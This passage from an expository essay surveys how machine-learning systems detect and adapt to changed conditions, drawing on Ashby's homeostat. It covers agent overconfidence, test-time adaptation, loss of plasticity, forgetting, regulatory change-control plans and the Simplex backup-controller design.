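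Agents are harder to judge because many steps lie between the first action and the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software repairs to agents built on three of the leading models of the time. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
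|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC is a more serious problem than the high estimates. A designer could subtract the excess if an agent were always too confident by the same amount, but these estimates were nearly as high for failed repairs as for successful ones. Although telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs almost equally.

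Harder tasks can widen the gap between a model's predicted and actual success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. All were overconfident, by 13 to 38 percentage points on the easier benchmark. On the harder one, their predictions fell by less than their success rate did, so the gap grew by two or three points.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed agents built on five models through long research tasks. At the end, the agents' stated confidence distinguished success from failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through no signal exceeded 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts about the first line revealed little about the final answer. Restarting when confidence in the final answer was low worked better than intervening earlier. This resembles Ashby's trial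 and error, with low confidence as the critical state, but it is safe only if a bad trial can run to completion without doing lasting harm.

Training against real outcomes can improve the signal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) recorded whether a small language model succeeded at household, text-adventure and shopping tasks, then rewarded it for stating a confidence at each step that matched the final result. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain came from the number of steps taken and the length of the output, which predicted success about as well in two of the three settings. After Hathidara removed their influence, the scores were still between 0.63 and 0.81. Training made another common signal worse, the spread of probability over the model's next words. On two of the tasks, this measure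 indicated the highest confidence on steps from failed attempts.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that also uses past outcomes but needs no further training, because it looks up how earlier attempts turned out. On a set of tasks where failed runs show no obvious sign of failure, it reached an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the agents' stated confidence. Both approaches need a record of past successes and failures, and after a shift that record may describe conditions that no longer hold.

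Unfamiliar tools are a more direct test of distribution shift. The monitor in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) checks whether an agent's calls to its tools fit the tools' specifications. When the researchers gave the agent tools it had not trained with, only 27 per cent of its failed runs contained the kind of error the monitor looks for. In most of the others, the agent sent malformed calls, invented tools or refused to make a required call.

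## Changing a trained model after the data have shifted

A warning that a model is failing helps only if the model can then change. Neural networks that alter themselves in use differ from the homeostat in what triggers a change, what changes, what stays the same and what stops the process, and many have no trigger.

### Adapting by lowering uncertainty

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. In one of the best-known methods, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, lowered the entropy of the model's own predictions. If the model gives answer c a probability p_c, the entropy is H = −Σ p_c log p_c. The more confident the model is in one answer, the lower its entropy. The method works through the inputs in batches:

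1. The model rescales its internal signals so that each has an average of zero and a standard spread within the current batch.
2. The model answers the batch.
3. The program calculates how to change the scale and shift applied to each signal so that the entropy of these answers falls, and takes one small step in that direction.
4. The model uses the new values for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1 per cent of the model's parameters, and the other weights stay fixed. No critical state triggers the process, which continues as long as inputs arrive.

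Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions were more often right in their tests and heavier corruption of the images raised entropy. Their method had an error of 44.0 per cent on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs spoiled by effects such as noise, blur and weather. Rescaling the signals without the entropy step gave 49.9 per cent. Adaptation also helped a model trained on photographed house numbers to read handwritten digits, cutting its error from 18.2 to 10.0 per cent. But when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, adaptation raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

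A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives each patient a score z and turns it into a probability of illness, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The only adjustable number is a shift added to every score. One step of entropy reduction, with a learning rate of 1, raises the shift by the sum of zp(1 − p) over the batch. The batch contains two ill patients with scores of 2 and a healthy patient with a score of −0.5, so the model initially diagnoses all three correctly.

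| Updates | Probability of illness, each ill patient | Probability of illness, healthy patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 38% |
| 1 | 91% | 45% |
| 2 | 93% | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 97% | 71% |

After the second update, the model wrongly diagnoses the healthy patient as ill, and each later update makes it more confident in that diagnosis. Total entropy falls at every step. Wang and colleagues knew that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the most likely answer, so they updated shared parameters over whole batches to prevent this. In this example, sharing the parameters causes the error, because the two ill patients outweigh the healthy one. A model that diagnosed everyone as ill with complete confidence would have zero entropy, much as a heater can bring its thermometer to the target reading by blowing warm air straight at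 it.

Later methods learn only from inputs that look reliable, usually those for which the model's predictions have low entropy, but this filter can let through many errors. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives an example from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where 28 per cent of the test images were used for adaptation and only 15 per cent were correctly predicted. Even if that 15 per cent is a share of all the test images, nearly half of the predictions the model learned from were wrong.

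### When it is better to do nothing

Adapting adds an error of its own, because the program has to estimate the shift from a limited batch of readings. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analysed this error exactly in a simple case. Two equally common classes have readings centred on μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ, and the trained model puts its dividing line at zero. If every reading then moves by δ, the program can leave the line where it is or move it to the average of the latest n readings. Moving it helps only when δ exceeds a critical size, about √(μ² + σ²)/√n for large batches. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, that is about 0.45 for 25 readings and 0.22 for 100.

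This looks like the critical state that Tent lacks. A designer could tell the program to adapt only when the average has moved far enough, but the average can also move for another reason. Suppose readings around 2 come from ill patients and readings around −2 from healthy ones, and the average rises from 0 to 0.5.

| Cause of the higher average | Error with the line at 0 | Error with the line at 0.5 |
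|---|---|---|
| Every reading is 0.5 higher | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Ill patients rise from 50% to 62.5% of the total | 2.3% | 4.4% |

When illness becomes more common, the best dividing line moves slightly to the left, so moving it to the right nearly doubles the error. Here, a program that examined the whole distribution of readings could tell the two causes apart. Jhawar and Wang also constructed two worlds with identical input distributions but different best actions. Adapting cuts the error from 56 to 25 per cent in one world and raises it from 21 to 53 per cent in the other. As with estimates of accuracy, no rule that uses only the inputs can be reliable in both.

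The order of the inputs matters too, because each update affects how the model handles the next batch. In Jhawar and Wang's tests, rearranging the same images could change which method did best. A rule based only on overall statistics could not detect the rearrangement. Keeping track of order helped in some tests but not all.

### Collapse and resets

Because the model learns from its own answers, its errors can compound until it gives the same few answers to every input. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, studied this collapse in long streams of photographs where one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. Starting with ETA, a relative of Tent that skips unreliable inputs, they compared resetting the whole model to its original weights at fixed intervals with resetting part of it when a warning appeared. The table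 gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with resets at fixed intervals | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with triggered resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

The warning is a measure of how concentrated the model's answers are. The program averages the model's raw scores over a batch, converts the averages to probabilities and calculates Σ p log p, the negative of entropy. With four classes, evenly spread answers give about −1.39, while a probability of 97 per cent for one class and 1 per cent for each of the others gives about −0.17. The program resets layers when the latest value exceeds the running average. The further the value exceeds the average, the more layers return to their original weights, starting from the output end, where corruption tends to begin. The layers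 nearer the input keep their adapted weights. A separate penalty pulls important weights back towards values they held during earlier adaptation.

This method is one of the closest in the field to Ashby's scheme, because the parameters change suddenly when a vital quantity leaves its normal range. However, they return to a known starting point rather than jump to a random setting. At that starting point the model was right only 1.3 per cent of the time on the hard stream, so a reset only lets gradual learning start again.

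Both the timing and the extent of the resets mattered. With a stronger base method called ROID, the complete system reached 21.4 per cent accuracy on one hard stream. Resetting at fixed intervals reduced this to 17.2 per cent, and resetting every layer reduced it to 16.0. False alarms did little harm, and in one test accuracy improved when a lower threshold caused more of them. But even the best method got nearly four in five answers wrong on the hard stream. Lim and colleagues had also used a small part of the hard benchmark to choose the system's constants, so these results do not show how it would do on a kind of stream that nobody had sampled.

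Collapse does not always happen. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no sign of it in Tent or two related methods during 256 batches of small corrupted photographs without a reset. Lim and colleagues followed some of their models for about 110,000 batches, so the shorter test is weak evidence about slow failures. The 2026 study also found that EATA, which filters its inputs, stayed within 0.09 percentage points on average of a method that only rescales the signals. This suggests that a strict filter can keep a model safe by blocking most adaptation.

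Another safeguard is to have the changing model learn from the answers of a second copy whose weights are fixed. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that this gave consistent results across learning rates, whereas a model learning from itself was much more sensitive to the learning rate. The fixed copy cannot drift, but any mistakes it makes under the new conditions will persist.

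### Several shifts at once

When a model is in use, a single batch may contain foggy pictures, noisy pictures and drawings. The average that Tent uses to rescale the model's signals then fits none of them well. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that larger batches helped, but the model still did worse than when it adapted to each corruption separately.

Updates for different kinds of corruption also conflict. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adapted one model separately to each of 15 corruptions and compared the directions in which its parameters moved. The average similarity was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and one corruption was close to 0 with some of the others. They therefore gave the model several sets of scales and shifts, with a router that chooses one set for each image. On a mixture of the 15 corruptions, accuracy was 55.5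 per cent without adaptation, 63.2 with Tent and 67.2 with the router.

This is Ashby's remedy of adapting in parts, since each set adapts only to the images the router sends it. But the parts need coordination. Without Fan and colleagues' rule for spreading the images among the sets, accuracy fell to 26.3 per cent, less than half that of the unadapted model. The full method took about two and a half times as long to run as the unadapted model.

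### Networks that lose the ability to learn

When correct answers do arrive, a designer can keep training the model. This works for a while, but a network that has trained for a long time on changing data may become slow to learn anything new. Researchers call this "loss of plasticity". It differs from forgetting, because a network can lose plasticity even if it keeps practising everything it has learned.

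Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on thousands of equally hard tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell apart two of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing. Early on, the network got up to 88 per cent of the test images right. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse. Many of its units had become inactive or duplicates of each other.

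Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow replacement of units to ordinary training:

1. The program scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its output were only 0.01, it would score 0.006.
2. At a very low rate, the program replaces the unit with the lowest score. The replacement gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the answers.
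3. The program protects each new unit from replacement for a set number of updates, because its score also starts at zero.

In one experiment, the last layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, so the program replaced a unit there about once every 200 updates.

These random replacements are the closest counterpart in modern machine learning to Ashby's stepping switches, but they happen all the time, not just on failure. The network loses a unit every 200 updates even when it makes no mistakes, and it gets no extra trials when it begins to fail. Gradient descent then adjusts the new random weights using correct answers. This makes each step far safer than a step of the homeostat, but it also prevents the network from jumping out of a bad arrangement when conditions change suddenly. The protected period resembles the delay that Ashby thought essential, because it allows time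 to find out whether a new setting works.

Continual backpropagation kept the network learning in the ImageNet tasks. In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 classes, five at a time. By the end, the ordinary network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, while continual backpropagation removed the deficit. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. The standard learning program did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, the robot recovered after each change. The standard program eventually failed even when the friction stayed the same, so changing conditions were not the only cause.

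Dohare and colleagues' results show that adding a random component to gradient descent helps a network keep learning, but they don't quite support the paper's conclusion that sustained learning needs one. With a simple penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, the network continued to improve over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. Continual backpropagation, which adds randomness, did better still. They also chose each method's settings by its average accuracy over the whole sequence of tasks, which nobody can do for a system whose future tasks are unknown.

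Later work gives clearer evidence of the problem than of the remedy. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. After every cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters outside their vocabulary tables, learned it more slowly right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters slowed only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, at first learned Vietnamese slightly faster as training went on, but eventually it slowed too. Mixing the languages together did not prevent the slowdown.

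Larger models can train for longer before they start to lose plasticity, but doubling a model's size less than doubles the amount of training it can take before the loss appears. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues infer that even very large models will lose plasticity if they train for long enough. This is an extrapolation, since leading language models are hundreds of times larger than the ones they tested.

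Random replacement has not always helped. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on the basic learning program in a set of simulated movement tasks, and the researchers suggest that the program lacked stability there rather than plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, which makes it hard to choose a remedy in advance. It divides existing remedies into those that restrain or disturb the weights and those that reset all or part of the network. A full reset is dangerous for a robot because it may leave an untrained network in control.

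### Learning without erasing

Forgetting is the opposite failure, in which new learning overwrites the old. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1. Training on B then brings it to −1, where the loss on A is 4. The homeostat lost old adaptations in the same way.

One remedy is to keep training the network on the old task, which requires storing examples of it. Dohare and colleagues report that the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together.

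A second remedy penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task. In the example, training on B would minimise (w + 1)² + λ(w − 1)², which gives w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). With λ = 1, w is 0 and the loss is 1 on both tasks. With λ = 9, w is 0.8 and the loss is 0.04 on A but 3.24 on B. When the tasks need different values of the same weight, the penalty can only trade loss on one task for loss on the other. It works much better when the tasks depend on different weights, because a program that can identify the weights that matter for A can leave the others free to change. Lim and colleagues use such a penalty to recover useful knowledge after a reset.

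The remaining option is to freeze the network's existing parts and add new ones for new tasks. This meets Ashby's condition for keeping an adaptation. The network then needs a rule for when to add a part, or it will grow without limit.

### A memory with two feedback loops

In *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments*, Li (2026) takes such a rule explicitly from Ashby. An associative memory recovers a complete stored pattern from a partial or noisy version of it. The classic design, the Hopfield network, stores a fixed set of patterns once, and adding too many leaves it unable to recall any of them. Li compares that network to a system with only the fast feedback loop and adds a slower one.

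- In the fast loop, the program sends each input to the most similar of its stored parts and adjusts that part gradually.
- In the slow loop, the program compares the current loss with its recent average. If the ratio exceeds an upper threshold, it either switches to a part that it recognises or freezes the current part and adds a new one. No further change of this kind can occur until the ratio has fallen below a lower threshold.

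The gap between the thresholds stops noise from triggering one change after another. A separate step merges parts that have become almost identical.

In Li's simplest test, inputs came from four groups of eight patterns each. The memory ended with exactly four parts in all eight runs, compared with an average of between five and six without merging. It scored 0.93 for remembering the first group, while a single store of limited size scored 0.14. In another test, Li had three kinds of memory learn 40 patterns in sequence. The score for the first pattern stayed near 0.82 in the memory with separate parts but fell from 0.82 to 0.48 in one with shared weights. A penalty on changing important weights did not slow this decline.

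A memory that disappears for a long time and then returns is harder to handle. With four memories to learn, the program created about 15 parts on average and stored the returning memory in about ten of them. A version that could not recognise old memories did much worse, creating about 67 parts. The program also handled gradual drift only up to a certain speed. Above that speed, it wrongly treated drifting patterns as new ones and kept adding parts.

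All of these tests used synthetic data. Li reports that the method chose a good number of parts without a search, but placed them no better than standard methods that had the same number of parts.

Li says the homeostat keeps its new setting after the disturbance that led to it is gone, but the glass-fibre test shows that it does not always do so.

Li's trigger also differs from Ashby's in two important ways. It needs the correct answer for every input to calculate the loss, and a model reading X-rays does not get those answers. It also responds to a rise in loss rather than a high level. If the loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio is 4 and the program may add a part. If the loss rises slowly or has been at 0.8 all along, the ratio stays near 1 and the program adds nothing. Ashby's relays closed when the magnet reached 45 degrees, however slowly it got there.

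The stopping rule also has a drawback. If a new part does not help, the ratio never falls below the lower threshold, so the program does not try another. Li tested a single threshold under similar conditions, in which adding a part did not reduce the mismatch. The program created 601 parts when five were enough.

| System | What triggers a change | What changes | What stays | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
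| Homeostat | a magnet past 45 degrees | the position of a switch | connections under hand control | every magnet back in range |
| Tent | nothing, since it runs on every batch | scales and shifts | over 99% of the parameters | the end of the data |
| Lim and colleagues' resets | answers more concentrated than usual | layers near the output | layers near the input | each reset is a single step, and gradual learning continues |
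| Continual backpropagation | nothing, since it runs on every update | all weights gradually, and little-used units at random | the more useful units, apart from gradual learning | the end of training |
| Li's memory | a sudden rise in loss | the number of parts, or which one is active | frozen parts | a fall in loss |

### What language models change in use

Most deployed language models do not seem to keep learning after release. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers freeze the weights of models such as ChatGPT before releasing them. In 2026 Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still described continual learning as something that could help, for example by letting coding agents adapt to an unfamiliar codebase without relying entirely on long prompts. Both papers treat fixed weights as the normal case, but neither surveys commercial products, some of which may update their weights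 more often.

While its weights stay fixed, a model's behavior can still change through the text it receives. An instruction in the prompt, or a note saved from an earlier session, affects the answers as a parameter would and stays the same until a person or program edits it. For example, a coding agent might find that a project's usual test command fails, try others, and save a note of the one that works. Later sessions load the note, so the agent behaves differently although its weights have not changed. If the agent revises its notes only when tests fail, the agent and its notes form an ultrastable system.

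Notes have practical advantages over new weights, because a person can read them, delete a bad one, and keep one customer's notes from affecting another's. But the weights stay fixed, so the repertoire contains only behaviour that the right text can draw out of the existing model. A wrong note can also persist for as long as a wrong weight if the agent's tests do not reveal the mistake.

### Approving a system that will change

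A system that has reorganised itself is no longer the one that somebody tested. If the system has few possible settings, a tester could try them all beforehand. At one minute per setting, testing the 25 positions of one homeostat switch would take 25 minutes, but testing all 390,625 combinations of the four switches would take about nine months. A neural network's weights can vary continuously, so a tester cannot try every combination. The alternative is to approve the rule by which the system changes and the limits on those changes.

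Since December 2022, American law has allowed the manufacturer of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Under the FDA's final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI, issued in December 2024, a plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the protocol.

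The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 43(4) will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. An unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial.

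Both sets of rules require a list of changes to the system, not of disturbances. Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a diagnostic model on data from recent patients if the new version detects at least 90 per cent of cases in a specified test. The manufacturer could then retrain the model in response to an unforeseen strain of the disease, just as the homeostat could respond to the glass fibre with settings that already existed. The plan would not cover a remedy that required a new kind of sensor or a different use of the device.

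The test also has to change with the conditions. Patients' results from before the new strain appeared cannot show whether retraining has dealt with it, so a protocol that specifies how to collect recent, correctly diagnosed cases is more useful than one that specifies a fixed set of old cases. Collecting new cases takes time, and until the retrained version passes, the manufacturer has to restrict the old version or keep using it.

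### A simple backup controller

If a machine acts quickly, its designer can limit the damage a bad setting does while the system is still searching. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor hands control to a much simpler controller if the machine nears the edge of the region from which the simpler one can recover. The designer has to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between the two controllers, but not the complicated controller, which may be a neural network that keeps changing.

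In the reversed-sign example, x′ = x + bu. Suppose that b is 1 and that the push u cannot exceed 5 in either direction. A backup controller with u = −4x, cut off at 5, can bring x back from anywhere below 5. At worst, a learning controller pushes outwards with full force, so that x′ = x + 5. If the monitor acts when x reaches 4 and the switch takes 0.1 seconds, x will be at most about 4.95 when the backup takes over, so the learning controller can try any setting without taking x beyond recovery.

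This meets one of the hardest conditions in Ashby's scheme, that the system must survive its failed trials. But the guarantee depends on what the designer assumed about b. If damage reduces b to 0.5, the backup can recover only from below 2.5, so a monitor that waits until x reaches 4 will act too late. If b reverses, the backup drives x away. The designer can prepare for any b between 0.5 and 1 by setting the monitor to act at about 1.7, but this leaves the learning controller less than half its previous range.
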